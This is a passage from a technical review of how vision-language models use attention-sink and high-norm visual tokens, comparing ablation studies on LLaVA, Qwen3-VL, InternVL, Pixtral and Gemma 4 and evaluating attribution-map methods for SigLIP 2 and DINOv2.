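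More detailed results come from a version of LLaVA-7B with CLIP that used one projector for the sinks and another for the remaining tokens, because a shared projector might handle such different vectors badly.

| Benchmark | All tokens | Sinks only | Other tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry (MathVista) | 23.4 | 28.9 | 21.8 |
| Algebra (MathVista) | 26.7 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
| Logic (MathVista) | 13.5 | 21.6 | 13.5 |
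| Questions about code (MME) | 55.0 | 72.5 | 57.5 |
| Object position (MME) | 136.7 | 63.3 | 141.7 |
| Reading text (MME) | 130.0 | 130.0 | 132.5 |
| College-level questions (MMMU) | 36.9 | 33.4 | 35.9 |
| Science questions (ScienceQA) | 69.6 | 65.3 | 68.9 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the gains are less convincing than they look. MME asks two yes-or-no questions per image and adds the percentage of correct answers to the percentage of images with both answers correct. Random guessing gives 50 + 25 = 75, so the score of 72.5 on code is no better than guessing. The logic test has only 37 questions, so a rise from 13.5% to 21.6% means eight correct answers instead of five. The geometry and algebra tests have more questions, but accuracy is low throughout. Luo and colleagues did not test the model without an image, so it is unclear how many of the science questions it could answer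 from the text alone.

With only the sinks, the model scored 130 on reading text, far above guessing and as high as with all tokens. The hypothesis did not predict this result, which is the best evidence in the table. CLIP's summary of an image strongly reflects any writing in it, as the typographic attacks tested by Jiang and colleagues showed. The language model can evidently extract that information from a few tokens, even though reading looks like a local task.

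The sink-only results with SigLIP come from a much smaller model, TinyLLaVA-0.5B, with one ordinary projector for all tokens.

| Benchmark | SigLIP, all tokens | SigLIP, sinks only | CLIP, all tokens | CLIP, sinks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations (BLINK) | 53.9 | 53.9 | 67.1 | 51.1 |
| Object position (MME) | 101.7 | 63.3 | 133.3 | 55.0 |
| Counting (MME) | 101.7 | 98.3 | 160.0 | 60.0 |

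With SigLIP, sinks alone were nearly as good as all tokens for counting, and clearly better than guessing. They were useless for locating objects with either encoder. The small model's unchanged BLINK score means little, because it was already close to guessing. The two models also have language models of different sizes, and the larger one's scores had more room to fall on every test, so the difference in counting may not come from the encoders. Luo and colleagues report detailed results without sinks only for CLIP.

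Moving the encoder sinks to the front of the visual tokens lets every later visual token attend to them under causal attention. This change raised the MathVista scores of four existing models by 0.4 to 1.8 points, or 4 to 18 more correct answers out of 1,000. Using separate projectors for sinks and ordinary tokens made a larger difference in a 3-billion-parameter model with SigLIP, raising its total MME score from 1455 to 1679. This supports the idea that the two kinds of token need different conversions, but it is not evidence that the sinks supply the additional correct answers, since the ordinary tokens also got their own projector.

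### Removing the sinks

The opposite experiment keeps the ordinary tokens and removes the dominant ones. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, before most of the work on visual sinks. They wanted to find out whether LLaVA-1.5 identifies an object from the patches that show it or from the high-norm background tokens that Darcet and colleagues had found in vision transformers.

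The researchers replaced selected visual tokens with the average visual token from 50,000 other images and measured the percentage of correct answers that became wrong. The table gives this percentage for image descriptions, yes-or-no questions about the object and open questions about it.

| Replaced tokens | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-norm tokens | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
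| Object tokens | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object tokens and their neighbours | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Tokens with the highest attribution scores | 5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Random tokens | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

The model clearly relies on the object's own tokens. The test is less informative about the high-norm tokens because there are so few of them, and replacing even the five tokens that an attribution method rated most important changed few answers.

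The choice of images also biased the tests against global tokens. Neo and colleagues used small objects and kept an image for the main tests only if the model failed to identify the object after they covered it with noise. This prevented the model from guessing the object from its surroundings, but it also excluded images for which an overall impression of the scene would have been enough to identify the object.

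Neo and colleagues found global information in background tokens. They applied the language model's output layer to visual tokens at intermediate layers and read off the most likely word. For a picture of apples, some background tokens gave numbers that may have referred to the count. When the researchers replaced these tokens at the input, the numbers still appeared at the same positions and the description didn't change. The language model must therefore have computed the numbers from other tokens. So global information in a background token at a middle layer does not necessarily come from the encoder.

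Kang and colleagues found that blocking the text's attention to language-model sinks had little effect on LLaVA's performance, while blocking its attention to the same number of random visual tokens clearly lowered it. They also found that the vectors these sinks add to the text tokens are much shorter than those from other visual tokens.

They then moved attention from sinks to other visual tokens in selected heads, which improved every model they tested. LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. The method also took attention from text sinks such as the beginning-of-sequence token, so the improvement doesn't show that visual sinks had been drawing too much attention away from the rest of the image. When Zhang and colleagues moved attention only from visual sinks, in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, attention to the relevant object roughly doubled or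 tripled but accuracy stayed about the same.

Fan and colleagues removed both kinds of sink from LLaVA-1.5-7B before the first layer of the language model. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Removed tokens | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 |
| Encoder sinks | 58.7 | 37.2 | 53.8 | 61.1 |
| Language-model sinks | 58.6 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 61.3 |
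| Both | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 |

LLaVA evidently doesn't need either kind for these benchmarks, but removing other tokens can lower its scores. Fan and colleagues also identified a much larger group of "dead" tokens, about 30% of the total, which look alike in every image and receive little attention. Removing them raised the overall average from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of the remaining tokens at random lowered it to 50.1.

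They conclude that encoder sinks are placeholders that don't describe the image, partly because these sinks are nearly identical across images. When they averaged the encoder sinks within each of 1,000 images, the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99. The nearest word embedding to these sinks was the meaningless fragment "igh", which is hard to reconcile with the "cat" that Luo and colleagues decoded from them.

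### Attention borrowed from the text

Zhang and colleagues defined sinks by attention alone. They used V\*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large photographs, and measured how the question's attention to the image was distributed. A visual token counts as a sink if it receives at least 100 times an even share of that attention and lies outside the object the question is about. For each language model, the table describes the layer where sinks received the largest share, excluding the first quarter of its layers.

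| Model | Language model | Sinks per image | Their share of attention to the image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 66 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 73 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 12 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 24 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 8 |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 76 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma 4 | 4.4 | 63 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma 4 | 2.7 | 66 |
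| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma 4 | 2.6 | 81 |

InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but have different language models, and their sinks receive 2% and 24% of the attention, respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the language model largely determines whether visual sinks appear. The comparison is useful but not controlled, because the two systems were also trained differently and ran with different system prompts. Size matters too, since InternVL3.5-8B and the smaller InternVL3.5 model both use Qwen3, but the smaller model's sinks receive only 8% of the attention. The comparison also doesn't rule out that the encoder influences which visual tokens become sinks.

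Pixtral is unusual because its single sink is at a fixed grid position and appears in all but the first few layers. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this sink, which is similar to the fixed-position tokens in SigLIP, on the language model.

To find out what sinks have in common, they compared keys. Every language model they studied also has a text sink, which is the very first token in Qwen3 and Mistral. Its key attracts almost any query. If a visual token becomes a sink for the same reason, its key should point in a similar direction. With $k_j$ for the key of visual token $j$, $k_t$ for that of the text sink and $\bar{k}$ for the average key of the image, the measure is

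$$c_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar{k}) \cdot (k_t - \bar{k})}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k}\rVert\,\lVert k_t - \bar{k}\rVert}$$

Subtracting $\bar{k}$ removes what all the image keys share. The next table shows how well this measure and several alternatives separated sinks from other visual tokens in the seven models where sinks took more than 15% of the attention. The score, AUC, is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen sink ranks above a randomly chosen other visual token, so guessing would score 50.

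| Feature of a sink | Average AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Long token | 80.1 | 25.0 |
| Short value vector | 72.0 | 8.0 |
| Short key | 77.4 | 49.0 |
| Similar scores for all queries | 78.4 | 65.0 |
| Key similar to the text sink's | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| The same, after subtracting the average image key | 99.9 | 99.0 |

Norm identifies sinks well in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 but fails in two of the Gemma 4 models. Even with an AUC of 99, dozens of ordinary tokens can rank above a sink in an image with a thousand or more tokens. In the Gemma 4 models, only 7% to 61% of the top-ranked tokens were sinks, compared with at least 95% in the other four models.

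Two interventions on 20 images show that the direction of a token's key causes the attention it receives. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the candidate sinks received 68% of the attention to the image. After Zhang and colleagues removed the part of the sinks' keys that pointed along the text sink's key, the sinks received none. Removing a random direction instead left their share at 66%. Zhang and colleagues also gave eight random visual tokens the text sink's key, and these tokens then received 91% to 97% of the attention to the image in the four models tested. Tokens given random keys of the same length received at most 9%.

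### Editing the keys of visual sinks

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted to remove the attention to sinks while changing as little else as possible. They selected visual tokens with $c_j$ above 0.5. With $u$ for the unit vector along the text sink's key and $m$ for the median of $k \cdot u$ over all image keys, they edited each selected key in every layer:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - (k_j \cdot u - m)\,u$$

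After the edit, the token attracts no more attention along $u$ than a typical visual token does. Its query, its value and the rest of its key stay the same. The table covers the four models with strong visual sinks and full attention. All figures are percentages. The last column gives the length of the sinks' contribution to the attention output before the edit, relative to the length of the whole output, in the layer where the sinks are strongest.

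| Model | Attention to the text sink | Accuracy on V\* | Unchanged answers | Sinks' part of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57 → 67 | 73 → 73 | 99 | 11 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54 → 68 | 73 → 73 | 98 | 13 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44 → 65 | 71 → 68 | 94 | 3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 40 → 51 | 50 → 50 | 97 | 16 |

The attention returned to the text sink and the answers barely changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the visual sinks' attention as borrowed from the text sink. The return is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the remaining weights grow in proportion whenever a token loses attention, and the text sink already had the most. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, proportional growth would explain the text sink's rise from 57% to 67% if the visual sinks had held about 15% of all attention. The evidence for a closer link is that the two kinds of sink have similar keys and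 similar values.

The value vectors also explain why the answers stayed the same. In these four models, a sink's value vector is less than a tenth as long as a typical visual token's and points in nearly the same direction as the text sink's. Fesser and colleagues call such sinks null sinks, and Pixtral's fixed-position token is one of them.

The edit can lower accuracy. Qwen3-VL-2B fell from 68% to 61%, which Zhang and colleagues traced to an early layer where the edit had created a new sink. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited brought accuracy back to 65%, compared with 66% in a second run without any edit.

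### Gemma 4 reads its image sinks

Most layers of Gemma 4 use a sliding window, in which a token can attend only to a limited number of tokens before it. In these layers, the question tokens cannot attend to the text sink at the start of the prompt because about 1,080 visual tokens separate them. Visual sinks appear in these layers, but not in the few layers with full attention.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the visual sinks replace the text sink by reducing the image to 261 visual tokens, so that the whole prompt fitted into the window. With this shorter prompt, the text before the image received 37% to 49% of the question's attention, up from zero, and attention to the strongest visual token fell by at least two thirds. Most of the attention to the earlier text was spread over tokens other than the text sink. The smaller image was also less detailed, so the window may not explain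 the whole change.

Gemma 4's visual sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and supply most of the attention output in the layers where they are strongest. Editing their keys changed the output more than it did in the other models, although the edit only slightly reduced the attention they received. After the edit, Gemma-4-12B gave the same answer to 85% of the V\* questions. On one set of larger photographs, however, the same edit hardly changed this model's output probabilities.

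The language model reads these sinks, but it may not get information about the image from them. If they stand in for a text sink, they could supply a vector that is almost the same for every image, like the broadcast sinks in DINOv2. Swapping the sinks' values between images would test this, but Zhang and colleagues did not do so.

### How far the findings agree

The studies select different tokens and change different things:

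| Study | How it selects sinks | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | high norm at the language model's input | replaces the tokens with an average |
| Kang and colleagues | large values in the language model's sink entries | blocks the text's attention to them |
| Luo and colleagues | high norm in the encoder | gives the language model only sinks or only other tokens |
| Fan and colleagues | both kinds of sink, separately | removes them before the first layer |
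| Zhang and colleagues | at least 100 times an even share of attention | edits their keys |

The encoder sinks of Luo and colleagues receive on average about seven times the attention of an ordinary token, far below the 100-fold threshold in Zhang and colleagues' definition. That definition therefore selects a more extreme group of tokens and could exclude those that contain a summary of the image.

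A summary can also be useful without being necessary. A language model given only a few encoder sinks has to use whatever they contain, but if only the sinks are removed, it still has hundreds of other visual tokens, many of which also identify the main object. Luo and colleagues' results support this reading, because leaving out the sinks lowered their CLIP model's score by at most 2.9 points on any of the eight benchmarks. This agrees quite well with Fan and colleagues' removal experiment.

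The type of question also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested the key edit on small details in large photographs, and Neo and colleagues asked about small objects. Luo and colleagues would also expect the sinks to be useless or harmful for such local questions. The removal experiment of Fan and colleagues covers a wider range of questions, but an average over several benchmarks can hide a loss on a small group of global questions.

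Editing a key also differs from deleting a token. The edit removes only the part of the key that the token shares with the text sink, so a head can still attend to the token's content through the rest of the key. The experiment therefore shows that the excess attention is unnecessary, but not that the token contains nothing. The short value vectors are better evidence against a useful summary, but Zhang and colleagues report them for the layer where the sinks are strongest. That layer is late in most of these models, so information could have passed to the text earlier.

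The sinks of Fan and colleagues could still contain a summary of the image, even though they are nearly identical. As with SigLIP's outlier tokens, a large shared part can make two tokens look alike even if the rest differs. If the image-dependent parts are equally long and orthogonal to the shared part and to each other, a similarity of 0.99 means that they are about a tenth as long as the shared part. A search for the nearest word embedding would mostly reflect the shared part and could return "igh" every time. A linear probe can use only the image-dependent part, so both decoding results can be correct. The layers of the language model might also use only that part.

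There is less evidence for these explanations in encoders without a class token. Luo and colleagues probed SigLIP's high-norm tokens. Zhang and colleagues studied Qwen3-VL, whose encoder started from SigLIP 2, but they selected sink tokens by attention in the language model. Qwen3-VL also merges four patch features into each visual token, so no high-norm patch reaches the language model on its own. Nobody has traced the same tokens from such an encoder through to the language model's answer.

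Findings still conflict even within a single model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Luo and colleagues found that encoder sinks receive seven times the usual attention from the language model, while Fan and colleagues report that they receive almost none. The groups selected tokens slightly differently, one using a norm above 100 and the other a norm above 75 in CLIP's last layer. LLaVA takes its visual tokens from the second-to-last layer, where the outliers are stronger, so the two groups may have measured partly different tokens. But this would explain the disagreement only if the two sets had little overlap.

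## Computing attribution maps for SigLIP 2

Many attribution methods for vision transformers start from the class token. In CLIP, the class token's row of the attention matrix gives one weight per patch, and a method can refine these weights or trace them back through earlier layers. SigLIP 2 has no class token. Its probe pools the final patch tokens into the image vector, so these methods need a different starting point.

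*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) adapts three attribution methods from CLIP to SigLIP 2. All three explain the matching score $m$, which measures how well an image fits a caption, by giving a value $\phi_i$ to each of the $N$ patches. Below, $h_i$ is the final token of patch $i$ after the last normalisation, which the pooling head receives, and $\tau$ is the caption's vector.

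### Attention relevance from the probe

The first method combines attention weights with gradients. An attention weight shows how much of another token's value a token takes in, and the gradient of $m$ with respect to that weight shows whether taking in more would raise the score. For each layer $\ell$, the method multiplies the two, sets negative products to zero and averages over the $H$ heads:

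$$\bar{A}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{n=1}^{H} \left(\nabla_{A^{(\ell,n)}}\, m \odot A^{(\ell,n)}\right)^+$$

Here $A^{(\ell,n)}$ is the attention matrix of head $n$, $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative entries with zero.

The gradient gives some protection against null sinks. Attention adds $A_{ij} v_j$ to token $i$, so the gradient with respect to $A_{ij}$ is proportional to the length of the value vector $v_j$. A token whose value vector is close to zero therefore gets little relevance, even if it receives a lot of attention.

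An $N \times N$ matrix $R$ then tracks how relevance moves between patches. It starts as the identity matrix, meaning that each token depends only on its own patch, and the method updates it at every layer from first to last:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^{(\ell)} R$$

In CLIP, the class token's row of $R$ is the finished map. For SigLIP 2, Baniecki and colleagues apply the same gradient rule to the probe's attention weights, which gives a single row $\bar{A}_{\text{probe}}$, and multiply it by $R$:

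$$\phi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \bar{A}_{\text{probe},j}\, R_{ji}$$

Suppose an image has two patches, a dog and some sky. The probe's row is 0.1 for the dog token and 0.9 for the sky token, but an earlier layer mixed content from the dog token into the sky token with a relevance of 0.8. The dog patch then gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 and the sky patch gets 0.9. Without $R$, the map would show 0.1 and 0.9.

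### Decoding one patch at a time

The second method, MaskSigLIP, computes the image vector that SigLIP 2 would produce if the probe gave all its attention to patch $i$:

$$u_i = W_O W_V h_i, \qquad e_i = u_i + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(u_i)), \qquad \phi_i = \frac{e_i \cdot \tau}{\lVert e_i\rVert\, \lVert \tau\rVert}$$

$W_V$ and $W_O$ are the pooling head's value and output matrices, and LN and MLP are its own normalisation and two-layer network. The patch's score $\phi_i$ is the cosine similarity between the resulting vector $e_i$ and the caption's embedding.

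MaskSigLIP needs no gradients, but it ignores the weight that the probe gave each patch. A token with almost zero weight can be the brightest spot on the map if its content matches the caption. The map therefore shows how well each token matches the caption by itself, which can differ greatly from how much the token contributed to the score.

### Gradients at the input of the pooling head

The third method is related to Grad-CAM, which was developed for convolutional networks. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of a score over all positions to get one weight per vector entry, then computes the weighted sum of the entries at each position. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or similar methods to vision transformers. Most of these papers did not fully describe how they adapted the method, including which tokens and layer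 they used.

The layer can decide whether there is a map at all. In a class-token network the final patch tokens get no gradient, so Grad-CAM at that point would be blank. Wall and colleagues found that many implementations use the normalised tokens entering a layer's attention step instead. SigLIP 2's final patch tokens do get gradients, because the pooling head reads them, and the adapted method, Grad-ESigLIP, uses them directly:

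$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_{h_i} m, \qquad \phi_i = \left(\beta_i\; \bar{g}\cdot h_i\right)^+$$

The vector $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient over all patches. The extra factor $\beta_i$ is a spatial weight from the last encoder layer $L$:

$$\beta_i = \text{minmax}\left(\cos\left(W_O^{(L)} k_i,\; W_O^{(L)} \bar{q}\right)\right)$$

Here $k_i$ is the key of patch $i$, $\bar{q}$ is the average query of all patches, and $W_O^{(L)}$ is that layer's output matrix. Minmax rescales the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Baniecki and colleagues use this cosine instead of the actual attention weights because the weights concentrate on very few patches.

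Both factors can favour dominant tokens. The gradient at a patch depends on the probe's attention to it, so if one token receives most of that attention, $\bar{g}$ mostly reflects the gradient at that token, yet the method applies it to every patch. The factor $\beta_i$ is high for patches whose keys match the average query, and tokens become attention sinks for the same reason. However, $\beta_i$ is only a rough guide to attention, because keys and queries don't normally pass through the output matrix.

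### Testing the three adaptations

Baniecki and colleagues tested the maps on grids of four ImageNet photographs, for example of a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop. When the caption names one object, the score is the share of the map that falls on the photograph of that object. A map spread evenly over the grid would score 0.25.

| Method | CLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 |
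|---|---|---|---|
| Attention relevance | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Patch decoding | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Gradient-based | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

No method is best for all three encoders. Patch decoding is close to chance for CLIP but by far the best for the larger SigLIP 2 model. Attention relevance does much worse on SigLIP 2 than on CLIP. Replacing the class token with the probe may be part of the reason, but the encoders also differ in training, size and patch size. Patch decoding can also fail in very large encoders. On a CLIP-type model with 32 layers, Baniecki and colleagues got maps they could not interpret, perhaps because so many layers had mixed the patches' information too thoroughly.

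These maps explain the caption as a whole. If it names all four objects, a single map can't show which word belongs to which photograph, and the scores fall to between 0.25 and 0.31. Baniecki and colleagues therefore recompute the map with different words removed and give each word its average effect on each patch. For the caption "black dog", the effect of "black" on patch $i$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\phi_i(\text{black}) - \phi_i(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\phi_i(\text{black dog}) - \phi_i(\text{dog})\right]$$

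where $\varnothing$ is the empty caption. This raised the four-object scores for the larger SigLIP 2 model to between 0.80 and 0.87.

For a single word, subtracting the map for an empty caption also helps, raising patch decoding for CLIP from 0.30 to 0.86. Much of a CLIP patch's similarity to a caption is apparently unrelated to the word and masks the part that depends on it.

### The exact split under average pooling

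A classifier that averages its patch tokens and applies a linear layer needs no such approximations. Its score for class $c$ is the mean of the position logits that Karjauv computed, $w_c \cdot z_i + b_c$, where $z_i$ is a final token and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the class's weight vector and constant. The exact contribution of patch $i$ is therefore its logit divided by $N$. Apart from the constant and the factor $1/N$, this is the class activation map, an older technique from convolutional networks. The gradient of the class score at every final token is $w_c/N$, so Grad-CAM gives the same map with negative values removed. If a normalisation layer follows the average, the patch contributions are exact only if one treats the normalisation's scale for that image as fixed.

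A class activation map shows one chosen class. Karjauv kept the scores of all classes at every position, which can reveal evidence that the average hides. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, Swin classified only 18.0% of images correctly, but the correct class scored highest in at least one position in 51.1% of all images. With many positions, the correct class has many chances to score highest somewhere, so this doesn't mean that a better readout would reach 51%. But when the network averages over positions, the surroundings can clearly outweigh a small object.

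SigLIP 2 allows a similar split only as far as the output of its pooling attention. That output is a weighted sum over patches, so each patch's contribution can be computed exactly. The head then applies normalisation and an MLP to the whole sum, and the result has no unique division among the patches.

### The attention a token receives

Qwen2.5-VL's encoder has neither a class token nor a probe. To decide which visual tokens to drop, *SinkPruner* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures importance by $s_j$, the share of attention that patch token $j$ receives in the encoder's second-to-last layer, averaged over all the patch tokens attending to it and over heads.

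The score $s_j$ is the same measure that identifies attention sinks, so a map of it ranks sinks, including null sinks, at the top by construction. The score doesn't depend on any output, so the map for a photograph is the same whether the question is about the dog in it or the weather.

All but four of the encoder's layers restrict attention to windows, and in these layers $s_j$ can only be used to compare patches within the same window. Each token's attention weights sum to one and stay within its window, so the average score is exactly $1/N$ in every window, whether the window shows a face or blank sky.

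Li and colleagues remove the 1% of tokens with the highest norms and replace them with a single averaged token before ranking the rest. In LLaVA-1.5, where they could use CLIP's class token for the ranking, skipping this removal lowered the MME benchmark score from 1754 to 1706. For Qwen2.5-VL, the complete method kept 91.8% of the original performance after dropping 89% of the visual tokens. This is good evidence that the selection helps save computation, but the result also depends on choosing dissimilar tokens and on a later step that uses the question. The result doesn't validate $s_j$ as an explanation. A filter based on norms can also miss sinks with ordinary norms.

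### Maps that highlight the background

Patch decoding assumes that the tokens on an object match its name better than the tokens around it. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested this on dozens of pretrained vision transformers. They scored each patch token with the model's classifier or, for models trained on captions, by its similarity to the text "a photo of a [class name]". Then they counted the images in which the average score was higher on the object than on the background.

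| Model | Images with a higher score on the object (%) |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 classifier | 98.4 |
| DINOv2-L with a classifier | 63.5 |
| DeiT-S classifier | 1.4 |
| Class-token model trained with SigLIP's loss | 22.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 4.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2.0 |

Schaffer and colleagues call an attribution map inverted when it scores the background higher than the object. Most maps were inverted for every contrastive image-text model they tested. Inversion does not mean a model is bad, since DeiT-S classified 90.6% of the same images correctly. With registers, the share of inverted maps was higher for the largest DINOv2 model (96.8% against 75.6% without them) but lower for DINOv2-L (41.1% against 63.5%).

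Schaffer and colleagues also prove, for a small one-layer transformer, that the same optimal outputs are compatible with normal, inverted and meaningless maps. A simplified version shows why. Suppose patch $n$ holds evidence $e_n$ for a class, attention adds $\alpha \sum_j e_j$ to every token, and the classifier divides by $\alpha$. The class token starts with no evidence of its own, so the results are

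$$\text{class token: } \sum_j e_j, \qquad \text{patch } n\text{: } \sum_j e_j + \frac{e_n}{\alpha}$$

If the object patch has evidence 3 and the background patches have 0, the class token gives 3 for any $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the object patch gives 6 and the background patches give 3. With $\alpha = -1$, the object patch gives 0 and the background patches give 3. With a very large $\alpha$, the object and background values are practically equal. The loss depends only on the class token, so training does not directly favor any of these solutions. In experiments on synthetic images, networks trained on the same data sometimes produced opposite kinds of map only because they started from different random values.

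It is unclear how far this applies to SigLIP 2. The released SigLIP encoders have no class token, so Schaffer and colleagues trained their own version with one. For such networks, they decode the patch tokens before the last layer, which skips that layer's value matrix. MaskSigLIP applies the same value matrix as the real readout, and the probe's weights are always positive, so a sign reversal like the one in the example could not go undetected in that step. The object's information could still have moved to background tokens in earlier layers, as Shi and colleagues found in other transformers.

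The grid test compares whole photographs, so MaskSigLIP's score of 0.89 doesn't show whether its maps distinguish objects from their backgrounds. A map that marked only the grass in the koala's photograph would get a perfect score. Comparing object and background patches in the released SigLIP 2 encoders would test this directly. Subtracting the map for an empty caption first would be worthwhile, since some background patches may score highly for any caption.

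### From visual tokens to pixels

Attributing a vision-language model's answer to visual tokens identifies the vectors that the language model relied on, while attributing it to pixels means looking for the parts of the image that shaped those vectors. Of the maps described so far, only attention relevance is meant to trace the content back to the input patches. The others stop at tokens in the last layers of the encoder.

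*ALign Once to Explain* describes a two-stage method that covers the whole route, using a SigLIP 2-type encoder with a Gemma language model. The first stage uses AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. It passes the score of an output word backwards through the language model to the visual tokens. At each layer, fixed rules divide each share of the score among the layer's inputs.

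The second stage goes through the encoder and relies on a special design called B-cos. In place of the usual product of weights and input, each B-cos unit with weight vector $w$ computes

$$|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\; \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

so its output shrinks when the input $x$ points in a different direction from $w$. The exponent $B$ controls how strongly. For any particular input, the first factor is just a number, and the unit acts as a linear one. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) points out that attention has the same property, because once the weights are known, the output is a weighted sum of the values. Multiplying all the layers together gives each final token $z_i$ as a single matrix times the pixel values $x$:

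$$z_i = W_i(x)\, x$$

The matrix $W_i(x)$ changes from image to image, but for a given image the equation is exact. If the first stage expresses the relevance of token $i$ as $g_i \cdot z_i$ for some vector $g_i$, the total relevance can therefore be divided among the pixel values $x_p$:

$$\sum_i g_i \cdot z_i = \sum_p x_p \sum_i \left[W_i(x)^\top g_i\right]_p$$

A token over the sky can thus pass its relevance to the pixels of a dog if its content came from those pixels.

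This method uses a B-cos copy of SigLIP 2, trained to reproduce the original's features. In the Base size, the copy classifies ImageNet images from captions almost as well as the original, with 77.2% accuracy against 78.1%. It also localises much better. On a grid test like the one above, 81.0% of the positive attribution in its own explanations fell in the correct photograph. For the original encoder, the figure was 54.4% with AttnLRP and 38.8% with integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

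Part of this advantage probably comes from the copy, not the explanation method. The researchers also built a similar copy of DINOv3, and several ordinary attribution methods, including integrated gradients, had localisation scores up to about 30% higher on that copy than on the original. The DINOv3 copy must therefore differ internally from the original, even though their features are similar, and the SigLIP 2 copy may not have the same sinks or global tokens as SigLIP 2. To explain the released encoder, one can continue AttnLRP from the language model through the original SigLIP 2. The resulting map is less focused, but it describes the network actually in use.

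## Interpreting a heatmap in which one image token dominates

Attention mixes information from different patches, so the position of an influential final token does not necessarily identify the part of the image responsible for its influence, as *SAP-ViT* (2026) points out. When an attribution map is bright over a dog's head, people usually conclude that the model relied on the head, but that conclusion is only safe if the token there still represents its own patch. Wall and colleagues found that papers often draw this kind of conclusion from Grad-CAM maps of vision transformers.

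Occasionally a bright square comes from a trivial mistake in arranging the scores into a grid. If someone leaves in the class token's score and drops the last score to make the rest fit, the class token's score lands in the top-left corner and all the others move by one square. Some of the papers that Wall and colleagues examined don't make clear whether the class token's score was removed first.

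Even without such mistakes, a map shows the evidence behind the output only if two conditions hold. The output must come from the patch tokens in the proportions shown on the map, and each token must contain mainly information about its own patch. Either can fail while the other holds.

### Does the output come from the patch tokens?

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested what they call the "patch integration assumption". It holds that the class token's final value is a weighted average of the patch tokens, with the class token's attention as the weights. They used four sizes of DINOv2 with registers, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and photographs from COCO. In these models, the last attention layer gives the class token the sum of two parts:

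$$o = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i}_{\text{patch part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j}_{\text{register part}}$$

An attention map shows only the weights $a_i$ of the patches. The class token's attention went mostly to the patches in the two smaller models, but more went to the registers in the two larger ones. In the largest model, the split varied a great deal from image to image, and for some images almost none of the attention went to the patches.

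The registers could still have been unimportant if their value vectors were tiny or repeated what the patches contained. To test this, Lappe and Giese let the last layer attend only to patches or only to registers, and used centred kernel alignment to measure how similar each result was to the normal output. In the two smaller models, the patch-only output matched the normal output almost perfectly. The match got worse as the models got larger, and in the largest model the register-only output was closer to the normal output than the patch-only output was. A classifier trained on the normal outputs, with one image per class, also did poorly on the patch-only outputs of the two larger models.

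The registers in the largest model probably contribute something that varies with the image. The alignment scores are better evidence of this than the classifier. If the registers added the same vector for every image, removing it could make a classifier trained with it less accurate, even if all the class information came from the patches. Centred kernel alignment subtracts the average over images first, so a constant vector would not affect the scores.

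This is surprising because the longest register in that model looks almost the same in every image, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. A few huge entries cause most of the similarity. Lappe and Giese found that layer normalisation scales these entries down before attention, so the keys and values can depend on the other entries, which may differ between images.

In one example, the largest model with registers produced a clean attention map, without the bright background spots of the original DINOv2. But the cosine similarity between the patch part of the layer's output and the whole output was −0.0092, so the vector that the map described was almost at right angles to the one the layer produced. Not every image was this extreme, but the registers had made the map cleaner without making it faithful to what produced the output.

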